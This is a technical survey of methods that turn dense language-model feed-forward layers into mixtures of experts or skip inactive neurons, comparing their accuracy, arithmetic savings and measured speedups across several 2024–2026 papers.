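Zhao and colleagues compared their untrained conversion with three other methods. LLM-Pruner and FLAP permanently remove parts of the model. CMoE, which Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, also converts the model into experts but uses the same arrangement in every layer. The table gives average scores on five multiple-choice tests: MMLU (57 school and professional subjects), two tests of school science, and two of everyday common sense.

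| Method at 25% sparsity | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| ExpertWeaver | 60.4 | 67.0 |
| CMoE | 57.2 | not tested |
| LLM-Pruner | 48.2 | 65.0 |
| FLAP | 45.8 | 58.7 |

ExpertWeaver beats the alternatives, but the drops in raw score understate the losses, because guessing would score about 30 on these tests. Llama-3-8B loses 29% of its advantage over guessing, and Qwen2.5-7B loses 18%. Both models drop most on MMLU, where Llama-3-8B falls from 65.3 to 47.0. The conversion could make the Llama model run at most 1.21 times as fast.

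A smaller dense model is harder to beat. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the untrained conversion with smaller models, but their paper includes the scores needed to do so. On the same five tests, Llama-3.2-3B averages 66.4 and Qwen2.5-3B averages 69.9. Each beats the converted version of the larger model from its family on every test. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 66.4, almost matches the converted Qwen2.5-7B, which still uses about 6.2 billion weights per token. Anyone who can download a good small model therefore has little reason to convert a large one at this level of sparsity. Conversion makes more sense for a model that has no smaller version, such as one a company has fine-tuned for its own use.

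The choice of sample texts matters somewhat. When Zhao and colleagues built the experts for Qwen2.5-7B from general web text instead of the task collection, the average score fell from 67.0 to 65.8. With only a quarter of the tasks, it fell to 63.9. Adapting the shared expert's size to each layer gave better MMLU scores than using one size throughout.

Multiple-choice tests may understate the damage, because the model does not have to write a long answer. Zhao and colleagues also converted a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step, skipping only 12.5% of the neurons. The converted model solved 16.8% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 6.1% for LLM-Pruner and 2.3% for FLAP. They do not give the original model's score, so the size of the loss is unclear.

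### Selecting single neurons or whole blocks

Before building any experts, Zhao and colleagues tried selecting neurons individually. For each token, they computed every gate, kept the half of the neurons with the strongest gate activations and set the rest to zero. Llama-3-8B still scored 68.2 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.9. Skipping half the neurons individually lowered the Llama model's score by 4.6 points, while skipping a quarter in blocks lowered it by 12.4.

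Selecting single neurons saves a smaller share of the layer's arithmetic than the share of neurons skipped, because the model must first compute all the gates, which hold a third of the layer's weights. Skipping half the neurons saves half of the remaining two thirds, or a third of the layer's arithmetic. Skipping a quarter of the blocks saves only a quarter, so selecting single neurons still saves more, and it degrades the model less.

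Skipping neurons in blocks loses accuracy because strong and weak neurons end up in the same block. Suppose eight neurons contribute 9, 1, 8, 1, 7, 1, 6 and 1 to a token's output, and we pair them in that order. Skipping the four weakest neurons removes 4 of the total 34, or 12%. Skipping the weakest pair removes 7, or 21%, even though it skips half as many neurons. Better clustering would group the strong neurons together for this token, but the same groups also have to suit every other token. In the converted Llama-3-8B, each block holds 224 neurons.

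Some of the gap comes from the router, because it has to predict which blocks will matter, whereas single-neuron selection uses the actual gate activations. Zhang and colleagues separated the router's effect from that of the blocks in T5 by testing an ideal router. The same test here would show how much accuracy a better router could recover.

Despite the loss, blocks suit graphics processors better than single neurons do, because picking thousands of scattered neurons for each token breaks up the large, regular multiplications that these chips do best. Pei and colleagues measured the difference on Llama-2 7B by comparing their blocks with WINA, which skips single neurons. The third column shows the speedup expected if running time fell in proportion to the amount of arithmetic.

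| Method at 25% sparsity | Arithmetic saved | Expected speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons (WINA) | 22.5% | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| Blocks (CMoE) | 16.6% | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Both together | 27.2% | 1.37 | 1.22 |

WINA saves more arithmetic, but the blocks run slightly faster. They deliver about three quarters of the expected gain, compared with less than half for single neurons.

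Smaller blocks are a possible compromise. In *DOT-MoE*, Bamba, Chavan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 148 while keeping the number of active neurons constant. Speed hardly changed, because their software combines all the experts into a few large multiplications. This depends on the software, however. When Pei and colleagues converted a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 16 experts per layer generally gave smaller speedups than using eight.

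### Retraining after conversion

A model that skips more than about half of its neurons usually needs retraining to be usable, so Zhao and colleagues also tested conversion as a starting point for further training. They split each layer of Qwen2.5-7B into 64 experts. Two shared experts run for every token, along with 14 of the other 62, so the model skips 75% of its feed-forward neurons. They then trained the whole model, including a new router, on 200 billion tokens of educational web text, using 128 Nvidia H100 processors. The averages below cover eight tests, so they differ from those for the untrained conversion.

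| Model | Active parameters | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 7.6 billion | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, converted and retrained | 3.5 billion | 63.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, dense | about 3 billion | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, dense | about 1.5 billion | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| LLaMA-MoE | 3.5 billion | 58.8 | 26.8 |

The retrained model scores 9 points below the original and 4.8 points below the dense Qwen2.5-3B. Zhao and colleagues note that the 3B model's training used 18 trillion tokens, 90 times as many as the retraining did. But the converted model inherited weights already trained on 18 trillion tokens, and it lost much of the knowledge they held. Its score fell by less than two points on a test of physical common sense but by 28.5 on MMLU.

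The small dense models are better for anyone choosing a model today, and they need no conversion. But for building a new mixture of experts, the results favour conversion over training from scratch. OLMoE, a mixture trained from scratch, averaged 58.9 after 500 billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues converted OLMo-7B, an older dense model from OLMoE's developers, and reached the same average after 200 billion tokens. This is close to the dense OLMo-7B's average of 60.8, but individual scores changed much more. The MMLU score rose from 30.7 to 45.0, while the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell from 77.1 to 61.2. The new training data therefore did more than repair the damage from conversion. Training the dense OLMo-7B on the same data would show how much the conversion itself lowered the scores.

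In a smaller experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of initializing the same mixture of experts with 1.3 billion parameters: splitting a dense model of that size, copying the layers of a smaller dense model, and starting from random weights. The split model performed best throughout training. The copied model learned quickly at first, but its lead over the one trained from scratch then shrank, perhaps because its experts began as duplicates. Splitting also had the advantage of starting from a larger dense model, which took more compute to train.

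The grouping also seems to matter during retraining. Over the first 20 billion tokens, experts built from gate activations had a lower training error than experts built as in LLaMA-MoE, where Zhu and colleagues split the neurons at random. This comparison, the study's closest to a random control, suggests that the clusters capture something useful, although the shared experts may account for part of the gain.

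### Other ways to form the experts

CMoE differs from ExpertWeaver mainly in using neuron activity on single tokens instead of task averages. Pei and colleagues run the model on eight passages of 2,048 tokens each and mark the ten most active neurons in each layer for every token. They put the neurons marked most often into the shared experts and group the remaining neurons into routed experts, placing those that tend to be active for the same tokens together. The router ranks the routed experts by the activity of one representative neuron from each.

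Their results support the idea of universal neurons. They chose the shared neurons using mathematics, science and code samples separately, and any two of the selections overlapped by 80% to 86%. If the shared experts held three eighths of the neurons, as in their main tests, random selections would overlap by about 38%. Still, the conversion depends on the sample text. A model converted using Wikipedia passages had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) of 5.9 on Wikipedia and 11.2 on general web text, while one converted using web text had 7.0 on Wikipedia and 9.2 on web text.

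Pei and colleagues also tested which parts of their method help. With 25% of neurons skipped and the same small amount of fine-tuning, MoEfication gave Llama-2 7B an MMLU score of 35.2. Replacing its router with theirs raised this to 37.3, and their full method reached 44.0. The last step both changed the clustering and added shared experts, so it is unclear which mattered more.

Other researchers use training to choose the groups. *ToMoE* (Gao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) freezes the model's weights and trains small added networks that assign neurons to experts and send each token to a single expert. A neuron can belong to several experts. Every token takes the same amount of computation, which makes the model easier to serve to many users at once. The method also prunes the attention layers. With half of all parameters active, Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 8.4, compared with 5.1 for the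 original model and 9.8 for the best method that removed parameters permanently.

Bamba and colleagues also freeze the weights and learn the groups and the router together, but they assign each neuron to exactly one expert. They argue that clustering by activation overlooks the outgoing weights, which determine what a neuron adds to the output. A very active neuron with tiny outgoing weights adds little. Their method, DOT-MoE, therefore adjusts the groups until the converted model's predictions resemble the original's. For Llama-3-8B, this takes less than three hours on eight H100 processors.

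Learning the groups helps considerably when a model skips many neurons. With half the feed-forward neurons active and no changes to the weights, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.3 on six tests with DOT-MoE and 55.5 with CMoE, compared with 80.6 for the dense model. With a quarter active, it averaged 63.3 with DOT-MoE and 40.3 with CMoE, which is only slightly above the score of about 38 expected from guessing.

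In *Spectral-MoE*, Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe (2026) let the number of active experts vary between layers and tokens while keeping the total constant. In their own version of DOT-MoE, with a quarter of the neurons active, this raised Llama-3-8B's score from 58.5 to 62.3 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 57.6 to 63.3. The improvement fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that layers need different arrangements. However, Bamba and colleagues had already published the same Qwen score without varying the number of experts, and both models remain about 17 points below their dense originals.

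The simplest of these methods, *MLPMoE* (Novikov, 2025), cuts each layer into slices in the neurons' existing order and runs all of them. Prediction error barely changed, which Novikov takes as support for the idea that dense layers are hidden mixtures of experts. But every slice still runs, so the result would be the same for a network with no modular structure. Novikov also set about 20% of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights to zero, mostly in the later slices, and reports only a 2.3% rise in perplexity. However, the test text was very predictable (the original model's perplexity was 1.09, and the minimum is 1), so this test may not reveal much damage.

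| Method | How it groups neurons | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertWeaver | similar gate activations across tasks | nothing, or the whole model on 200 billion tokens |
| CMoE | active for the same tokens | nothing, or small added matrices on 4 million tokens |
| ToMoE | learned, with overlaps | the groups and the router |
| DOT-MoE | learned, without overlaps | the groups and the router, with optional fine-tuning |
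| LLaMA-MoE | at random | the whole model on 200 billion tokens |
| MLPMoE | in their existing order | nothing |

### Speed and practical use

The measured speedups are modest, even for models that skip most of their neurons.

| Converted model | Neurons skipped | Speed relative to the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, CMoE | 25% | 1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, CMoE | 25% | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ExpertWeaver, on an A100 | 75% | 1.21 |
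| Qwen2.5-7B, ExpertWeaver, on an H100 | 75% | 1.06 |
| Llama 8B, MLPMoE | none | 0.79 |

The speeds for ExpertWeaver come from the retrained model, which uses less than half as many weights per token as the original. Zhao and colleagues tested it with up to 128 requests at once, and handling many requests together reduces the benefit of skipping weights. On the newer H100, total output rose by only 6%, although each user waited about half as long for each new token. They did not report a speed for the conversion without retraining at 25% sparsity, so its accuracy and the measured speedups come from different models. An earlier conversion, *Read-ME*, by Cai and colleagues (2024), reduced the average waiting time by up to 6.1%.

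MLPMoE is slower than the dense model because it replaces each large multiplication with 16 smaller ones and skips none of them. Setting weights to zero made it even slower because the computer still multiplies by the zeros. Each test took 8.2 seconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for the original model.

Many current models are already mixtures of experts, so a method that works only on dense models has fewer and fewer uses. Pei and colleagues therefore also split the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture with about 3 billion active parameters, into smaller ones. The split made the model 14% faster but lowered its average score on three tests from 75.6 to 68.6. Taking the majority vote of five answers brought the score back to 75.5 but required running the model five times.

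None of these papers reports that a company serves a converted model to customers, although several of the researchers work at Huawei, Amazon, Samsung and ByteDance. A company could be using one without announcing it. LLaMA-MoE is the closest to general use because other groups test the finished model as a baseline, but so far its use has been in research.

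## Grouping inputs instead of neurons

The conversions described so far sort a layer's existing neurons into experts, so they work well only if those neurons divide into groups. The layer's input vectors may divide more cleanly. If they fall into many distinct kinds, a few weights might be enough to process each kind, even if every original neuron helps process every kind.

*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adserà, 2025) proposed that a mixture of experts with few active neurons can closely imitate the feed-forward layers of trained dense models. The experts can have entirely new weights. The claim applies only to the vectors that a layer receives when the model reads real text, and two theorems show why this restriction matters.

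### When sparse experts can copy a layer

The simplest job for a layer is to pass on its input unchanged. Boix-Adserà proved that a sparse mixture cannot do even this if the inputs are Gaussian, meaning that each of a vector's $d$ numbers comes independently from a bell curve. Suppose the mixture has $m$ experts with $n$ neurons each, runs $k$ of them for each token and gives them equal weight. Scale the inputs so that their average squared length is 1. Then there are fixed positive numbers $c$ and $c'$ such that the average squared error is always above $c'$ if

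$$kn<\frac{d}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad m^k\le e^{cd}.$$

The proof divides the inputs into regions by which experts run. Within one region, the mixture is an ordinary layer with $kn$ neurons. It receives only $kn$ weighted sums of the input, so it loses the information in more than half of the $d$ dimensions. It could still do well if the region were almost flat in those dimensions, but a Gaussian input rarely falls in such a region. The second condition rules out mixtures with so many combinations of experts that almost every input has one that suits it.

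Real activations have more structure than this. They are roughly sums of a few dictionary vectors, which is the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. In the simplest case, every input is a single dictionary vector. Suppose a layer has to copy its input, and each token is (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1). A dense layer needs four neurons, because each neuron writes in only one direction and the outputs point in four independent directions. A mixture can use four experts with one neuron each. For the token (0, 0, 1, 0), the router runs only expert 3, which reads the third number and writes it to the third position of the output. With vectors of $d$ numbers, the mixture runs one neuron per token, while the dense layer runs $d$.

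The same mixture fails on an input such as (0.4, −0.7, 0.5, 0.2), which a Gaussian could easily produce. Running only the best expert keeps the −0.7 but loses 48% of the vector's squared length.

The second theorem extends the example to any linear function $Ax$ and to inputs that combine up to $k$ dictionary vectors $v_i$ of length 1, provided that the vectors are nearly perpendicular. Each vector gets a one-neuron expert, which measures how much of $v_i$ the input contains and adds that amount of $Av_i$ to the output:

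$$Ax\approx\sum_{i\ \text{active}}(v_i\cdot x)\,Av_i$$

The matrix $A$ can be anything, even random numbers. A layer whose weights have no modular structure can still have a sparse substitute, because the substitute only needs structure in the inputs. Boix-Adserà extends the result to some polynomial functions, but real feed-forward layers are neither linear nor polynomial. The theorems make the hypothesis plausible, but testing it requires an experiment.

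### Training experts to imitate a layer

Boix-Adserà tested the middle feed-forward layers of three small models: Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. The tests used distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher was the original layer, and the students trained on about 4 million vectors that reached it while the model processed Wikipedia articles. Some students were dense layers of various sizes. The others were mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 one-neuron experts, with an added shared expert that had as many neurons as there were active experts.

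For a given number of active neurons, the mixtures reproduced the outputs much better than the dense students did. In some cases with Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, a mixture matched a dense student that had eight times as many active neurons.

The mixtures also had far more weights in total, which could explain their advantage. As a control, Boix-Adserà replaced the real vectors with Gaussian ones that had the same mean and the same correlations between their numbers, and trained the same kinds of student. The mixtures then had no significant advantage, so extra weights alone are not enough. The control also goes beyond the theorem, which covers at most $111c$ active experts, with $c$ unspecified, when there are 10,000 experts and $d$ is 1,024. Gaussian vectors have no structure beyond means and correlations, so the result shows that some additional structure in the real vectors matters.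 That structure could be tight clusters of similar tokens instead of sums of dictionary vectors.

Shared experts reduced the student's error. With 256 active neurons in Pythia-70M, a student that divided them equally between shared and routed experts left 2.3% of the output's variance unexplained, compared with 3.0% for a student with only routed experts.

The experiment measured only how closely a student matched one layer's output. Boix-Adserà did not put the students back into the models to see whether the models still predicted text well, and did not examine what the experts respond to. Errors could also build up if students replaced every layer.

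### The cost of choosing among 10,000 experts

The graphs compare students by their active neurons, which leaves out the computation needed to score every expert. In the example where each input is one of $d$ dictionary vectors, a plain router compares the token with $d$ vectors of $d$ numbers, which takes $d^2$ multiplications. The dense layer needs $2d^2$, so the mixture saves only about half the arithmetic, even though it runs one neuron instead of $d$.

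The problem is worse in the actual experiments. EleutherAI's model card *pythia 70m* lists a width of 1,024 for Pythia-410M, and *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) lists 4,096 neurons for each of its feed-forward layers. The dense layer therefore needs 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 multiplications per token, or about 8.4 million. A plain router over 10,000 experts needs 10.2 million multiplications before any expert runs.

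Boix-Adserà used a low-rank router, which reduces the token to $r$ numbers and then computes the scores from those. This lowers the number of multiplications from $md$ to $(m+d)r$. For Pythia-410M, $r$ was 256.

| Part | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|
| Original dense layer | 8.4 million |
| Plain router, 10,000 experts | 10.2 million |
| Plain router, 100,000 experts | 102.4 million |
| Low-rank router, 10,000 experts | 2.8 million |
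| Low-rank router, 100,000 experts | 25.9 million |
| 256 active neurons | 0.5 million |

With 100,000 experts, even the low-rank router needs three times as many multiplications as the layer the mixture is meant to replace. With 10,000, the mixture can save some arithmetic. If it matches a dense student of 2,048 neurons with only 256 active ones, the total falls from 4.2 to 3.3 million multiplications, a saving of 20%, even though 88% fewer neurons are active. If the mixture still needs one-eighth as many active neurons to match a smaller dense student, it uses more multiplications than any student with fewer than about 1,575 neurons.

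The low-rank router also made the students more accurate on real activations, although it can express fewer choices than a plain router. Boix-Adserà left the reason as an open question. One possible explanation, from *L2R* (2026), is that a plain router uses vectors that the model did not shape for telling experts apart, and compressing them first gives the router a separate space for doing so. But this explanation comes from ordinary mixtures with few experts and may not apply to mixtures with 10,000.

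In a follow-up, *MoRE*, Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) call the 2025 test "a limited distillation setting" and pretrain whole models with low-rank routers. With 8,192 experts, a single layer processed prompts 1.8 to 4.5 times as fast as the same layer with a plain router, but generated text at a similar speed. When the researchers used the saved arithmetic to add experts, their models had five to six times as many weights and 4% to 15% lower perplexity for the same total arithmetic. The results support the low-rank router, but they don't test whether dense models contain hidden mixtures of experts, because these models had experts from the start.

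Their measurements also suggest that one-neuron experts are impractical on graphics processors. They compared a layer of 1,792 experts, each with 56 neurons, with a layer of 150,544 one-neuron experts that needed the same amount of arithmetic. The one-neuron layer took 5 to 71 times as long, depending on how many tokens it processed at once.

### Putting sparse substitutes into a model

Oldfield and colleagues did test how well a model predicts text with a substitute layer in place. They worked with four models of up to 3 billion parameters, and their aim was interpretability. Their substitute, called a Mixture of Decoders, keeps a full set of neurons running and lets a few experts rescale what those neurons write. If $z$ holds the neurons' activations, $D$ their outgoing weights and $a$ the experts' mostly zero scores, the output is

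$$y=(C^{\top}a)*(D^{\top}z),$$

where each row of $C$ belongs to one expert and $*$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. An expert therefore needs only one row of weights, which makes tens of thousands of them affordable to store.

The main comparison was with transcoders, which also aim to make dense layers easier to study. A transcoder is a wide layer that imitates a dense layer using a few active features. At every level of sparsity tested, the models lost less accuracy in predicting text with a Mixture of Decoders than with transcoders. Single experts could also identify topics such as categories of news about as well as single transcoder features could.

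They increase the computation needed to run the model. In Pythia-410M, the substitute layer still computes all 4,096 neurons, and scoring 28,658 experts adds about 29 million multiplications, so it needs roughly 4.5 times the arithmetic of the original layer. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation for scoring the experts.

### Sparse Expansion

Sparse Expansion uses groups of inputs more simply, by giving each group its own reduced copy of the original weights. *Sparse Expansion and Neuronal Disentanglement* (2024) introduced the method as a way to speed up language models. The later version of the paper, *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2025), presents it mainly as a tool for studying neurons.

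The method requires no retraining. It runs the model on sample text and collects the vectors that reach each feed-forward weight matrix, then reduces them to fewer dimensions and sorts them into 16 clusters with k-means. Each cluster gets its own copy of the matrix, and an existing pruning method, SparseGPT, removes the weights that matter least for that cluster's inputs. When the model runs, each token uses the copy for its nearest cluster. The gate and up projections share one cluster assignment and the down projection has its own, which gives 256 combinations.

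Suppose a neuron has the incoming weights (2, 2, 2, 2). In one cluster of tokens only the first two inputs are active, and in the other only the last two. A single pruned copy that keeps two weights will be wrong for some tokens. Two copies, (2, 2, 0, 0) for the first cluster and (0, 0, 2, 2) for the second, give the right answer for every token and still use only two weights per token.

Pruning a single copy for all inputs is a natural control because it removes the same share of weights without clustering. The table compares perplexity on Wikipedia text. The models in the last two rows keep two of every four weights, a pattern that suits Nvidia's chips, and store each remaining weight in 4 or 3 bits.

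| Compression | Llama-2-7B, one copy | Llama-2-7B, 16 copies | Llama-2-70B, one copy | Llama-2-70B, 16 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | – | 3.32 | – |
| Half the weights removed | 5.71 | 5.58 | 3.90 | 3.88 |
| Two of four removed, 4 bits | 7.28 | 6.57 | 4.90 | 4.76 |
| Two of four removed, 3 bits | 13.08 | 7.08 | 5.26 | 5.06 |

Clustering the inputs always helps, so the clusters capture real structure in the inputs. The benefit is large only when compression has badly damaged the model, and it is much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. With half its feed-forward weights removed, Llama-3.2-1B scored 28.7% on exam questions using Sparse Expansion and 25.0% using one pruned copy. The unpruned model scored 37.7%, and guessing would give 25%.

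Sawmya and colleagues timed single weight matrices with 4-bit compression on an Nvidia RTX 3090, processing one input at a time. The times are in microseconds.

| Matrix size matches | Dense | One compressed copy | Sparse Expansion | Speedup over dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, gate and up | 227 | 45 | 76 | 3.0 |
| 7B, down | 114 | 24 | 75 | 1.5 |
| 70B, gate and up | 1,168 | 216 | 241 | 4.8 |
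| 70B, down | 556 | 109 | 138 | 4.0 |

All of the speedup comes from compression. A single compressed copy is faster in every case, and choosing among copies gives up some of that speed for accuracy. The times include a stand-in for the router that may be slower than the real one. Neither version of the paper reports the speed of a whole model. Serving many users at once would also reduce the gain, as it does when a model skips neurons.

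Storage is the larger obstacle. Sixteen copies with half their weights removed hold eight times as many weights as the original. With 4-bit compression, each copy and its record of which weights remain take about 3/16 of the original space, so all 16 take three times the original space. For Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward weights would grow from 8.7 to about 26 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes on the card used for the timings. Sawmya and colleagues consider the method impractical without further work to reduce its memory use.

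A larger model would be a better use of that memory. Llama-2-13B with one 4-bit copy has a perplexity of 6.11, compared with 6.57 for Sparse Expansion on the 7B model, and its feed-forward weights take up about an eighth as much space. The 13B model has twice as many feed-forward weights to process as the 7B model, but choosing among copies already more than doubles the compressed 7B model's feed-forward time. The 13B model's attention layers would still take longer.

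### Neurons that separate similar inputs

Sparse Expansion has been more useful for finding out why some neurons are hard to compress. Across many tokens, most neurons produce values before the activation function that roughly follow a bell curve, but a few have a very different distribution. Sawmya and colleagues measure this difference by the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other, and call the most unusual neurons "Wasserstein neurons".

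These neurons often produce very different values for similar inputs. In Llama-3-8B, pruning the 3% of neurons with the largest distances harmed the model far more than pruning a random 3%. The neurons with the largest distances also gained the most from separate copies. When 90% of the weights were removed from two neurons in Llama-2-7B, one unusual and one ordinary, Sparse Expansion reduced the error much more for the unusual one. Each copy handles only some of the inputs, so it has fewer similar ones to keep apart than a single set of weights would.

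*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that these neurons use negative values before the activation function, mainly to separate grammatical words such as determiners and prepositions. Blocking only the negative values in a few of these neurons per layer greatly increased the model's prediction error. Swish turns negative values into small numbers, so a method that skips neurons with weak gate activations could discard this grammatical information.

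## Skipping inactive neurons in running models

Contextual sparsity skips individual neurons, chosen separately for each token. The neurons don't have to form groups, so the method can work in a model with no modular structure. Researchers have measured its speed on several kinds of hardware. Its main problem appears when a computer serves many users at once, and using groups of neurons might solve it.

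The computer first estimates which neurons will matter for a token, then fetches only their weights from memory and computes with those. According to Together AI's *TEAL* (2024), most of the time saved for a single user comes from fetching fewer weights.

An early system, Deja Vu (2023), used small trained networks to predict which neurons of a ReLU model would be active. PowerInfer (2024) adapted the idea to home computers by keeping the most frequently active neurons on the graphics card and the rest in ordinary memory. *SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a speedup of up to 11.69 times for PowerInfer. That figure comes from computers where the model does not fit on the graphics card, so the slow link between the two memories also slows the ordinary model it is compared with.

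### Gates, inputs and predictors

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) divides current methods into three families by how they choose what to skip.

Gate-based methods compute every neuron's gate, then skip the up and down weights of neurons whose gates are nearly closed. Zhao and colleagues did this when they selected single neurons. Because these methods still compute every gate, they can save at most two thirds of the layer's arithmetic.

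Input-based methods use the vector that enters a weight matrix to determine which weights to skip. Each number in the vector multiplies one column of weights, so the computer can skip the columns whose numbers are close to zero. In the gate and up projections, skipping a column drops part of the input to every neuron. In the down projection, each column belongs to one neuron, so skipping a column skips a whole neuron. These methods need no predictor and reduce the computation for all three matrices.

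Predictor-based methods estimate the activations before computing any of them. They can skip all three sets of a neuron's weights, but the predictor takes time to run and sometimes misses a neuron that matters.

### How much current models can skip

Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many activations different models can skip before their accuracy suffers. They kept just enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen share of the total size, and set the rest to zero. For example, if six activations have sizes 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three make up 90% of the total, so a 90% threshold skips half the neurons. They lowered the threshold until the model retained only 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over nine tests. The table shows the share of activations that Google's Gemma 3 models could skip at that point.

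| Model | Final activations | Gates | All matrix inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% | 66% |

Larger models can skip more of their neurons, but size is not the only factor, since Llama 3.1 8B could skip only 52%. The 27B model's result for final activations fits inneratom-ai's estimate that the model needs 21.5% of its neurons for ordinary text. Training for conversation raised the share that the 27B model could skip from 74% to 84%.

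The column for final activations shows what a perfect predictor could achieve. Without one, the model must compute the gate and up projections to get these values, which is two thirds of the work. Skipping the 53% of neurons in the gate column saves only about 35% of the layer's arithmetic, because the gate projection must still be computed in full. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore consider input-based methods the most practical choice without a predictor.

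The limits varied considerably between tests, so a threshold tuned on one kind of text may skip too much on another. The experiment measured accuracy but not the models' speed.

### Speeds measured in 2026

Three studies from 2026 timed whole models. The first, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *WiSparse*, used an input-based method that also considers the weights. It scores each input number $x_i$ by

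$$s_i=|x_i|\,g_i^{\alpha},$$

where $g_i$ is the length of the column of weights that $x_i$ multiplies, and $\alpha$ is a setting chosen for each layer. Suppose one input is 0.5 with a column of length 4, and another is 1 with a column of length 1. A method that looks only at the inputs would drop the first, although it adds twice as much to the output. With $\alpha=1$, the scores are 2 and 1, so WiSparse keeps it.

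*Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on TEAL, which skips small inputs without considering the weights. It adds SPON, a learned constant in each layer that makes up for what the skipped inputs would typically have contributed and requires almost no extra computation.

SVDP, Serbin and colleagues' predictor-based method, works on models with ReGLU layers, which are gated layers that use ReLU instead of Swish. The gates in these layers produce exact zeros, and the three models tested skip about 90% of their neurons on average.

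| Method | Model | Processor | Requests at once | Share skipped | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSparse | Llama-3.1-8B | Nvidia H20 | not given | 50% of inputs | 1.17 |
| WiSparse | Mistral-7B | Nvidia H20 | not given | 50% of inputs | 1.21 |
| SPON | Llama3-8B | Nvidia A6000 | 1 | 50% of inputs | 1.50 |
| SPON | Mistral-7B | Nvidia A6000 | 1 | 50% of inputs | 1.63 |
| SVDP | ProSparse-LLaMA2-7B | Nvidia RTX 3090 | 1 | about 90% of neurons | 1.64 |
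| SVDP | TurboSparse-Mistral | Nvidia RTX 3090 | 1 | about 90% of neurons | 1.73 |
| SVDP | SparseQwen2-7B | Nvidia RTX 3090 | 1 | about 90% of neurons | 1.81 |

WiSparse reduced the arithmetic of Llama-3.1-8B by 46%, which would make the model 1.86 times as fast if time fell in proportion. Its speed rose only 17%, from 153.5 to 179.9 tokens per second. SPON skipped the same share of inputs in a nearly identical model and gained 50%. The most likely reason for the difference is hardware. WiSparse was tested on an H20, which already ran the dense model 3.6 times as fast as the A6000 used for SPON, so work that skipping does not reduce probably took up a larger part of each token's time. Differences in software may also contribute.

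WiSparse lowered the Llama model's average on six tests from 65.6 to 63.6, while TEAL lowered it to 59.6 at the same sparsity. Chen and colleagues mainly compared WiSparse with other skipping methods, so it remains unclear whether a smaller dense model would do better at the same speed. TEAL alone raised the perplexity of Llama3-8B from 6.75 to 8.34. Xu and colleagues added SPON and brought it down to 7.83, which removed about a third of the increase without reducing speed.

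SVDP damaged its models least, lowering average scores by 0.1 to 0.7 points for the settings in the table. But a model first has to be retrained to use ReLU. When Serbin and colleagues applied SVDP to an ordinary Qwen2-7B with a Swish gate, skipping only a quarter of the neurons lowered its score on programming problems from 61.0 to 49.4.

Tests by Serbin and colleagues also show that short answers are a poor guide to quality. On ProSparse-LLaMA2-7B, predictors in the style of Deja Vu gave the same speedup as SVDP and barely changed the score on easy science questions. But they reduced the score on programming problems from 17.7 to 2.4, while SVDP kept it at 17.7. The researchers trained the Deja Vu predictors themselves, so better training might narrow the gap.

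A method also has to update its choice of neurons as the model writes. GRIFFIN, which picks neurons once from the prompt and keeps them for the whole answer, lowered the same model's score on trivia questions from 62.9 to 35.7 when it skipped half the neurons.

### Why time falls less than arithmetic

SVDP's calculations show where the savings disappear. Its predictor is a rough copy of the gate projection:

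$$m=H(ABx+b)$$

The matrix $B$ compresses the token's 4,096 numbers to 256, and $A$ expands these into one estimate per neuron. The values in $b$ shift each neuron's threshold, and $H$ turns positive results into 1 ("compute") and the rest into 0 ("skip"). The thresholds are lower for neurons that are more harmful to skip.

In ProSparse-LLaMA2-7B, the predictor rules out about half of each layer's 11,008 neurons. The computer then calculates the gates of the other half. Most of these are zero too, so it uses the up and down weights of only the remaining 10% of neurons.

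| Step | Multiplications per token in one layer |
|---|---|
| Dense layer | 135.3 million |
| Predictor | 3.9 million |
| Gates for half the neurons | 22.5 million |
| Up and down weights for 10% of the neurons | 9.0 million |
| Total with SVDP | 35.4 million |

The layer needs 3.8 times less arithmetic. Skipping 90% of the neurons would have reduced it tenfold if this required no extra computation, but the predictor and the unnecessary gates account for about 62% of the remaining arithmetic.

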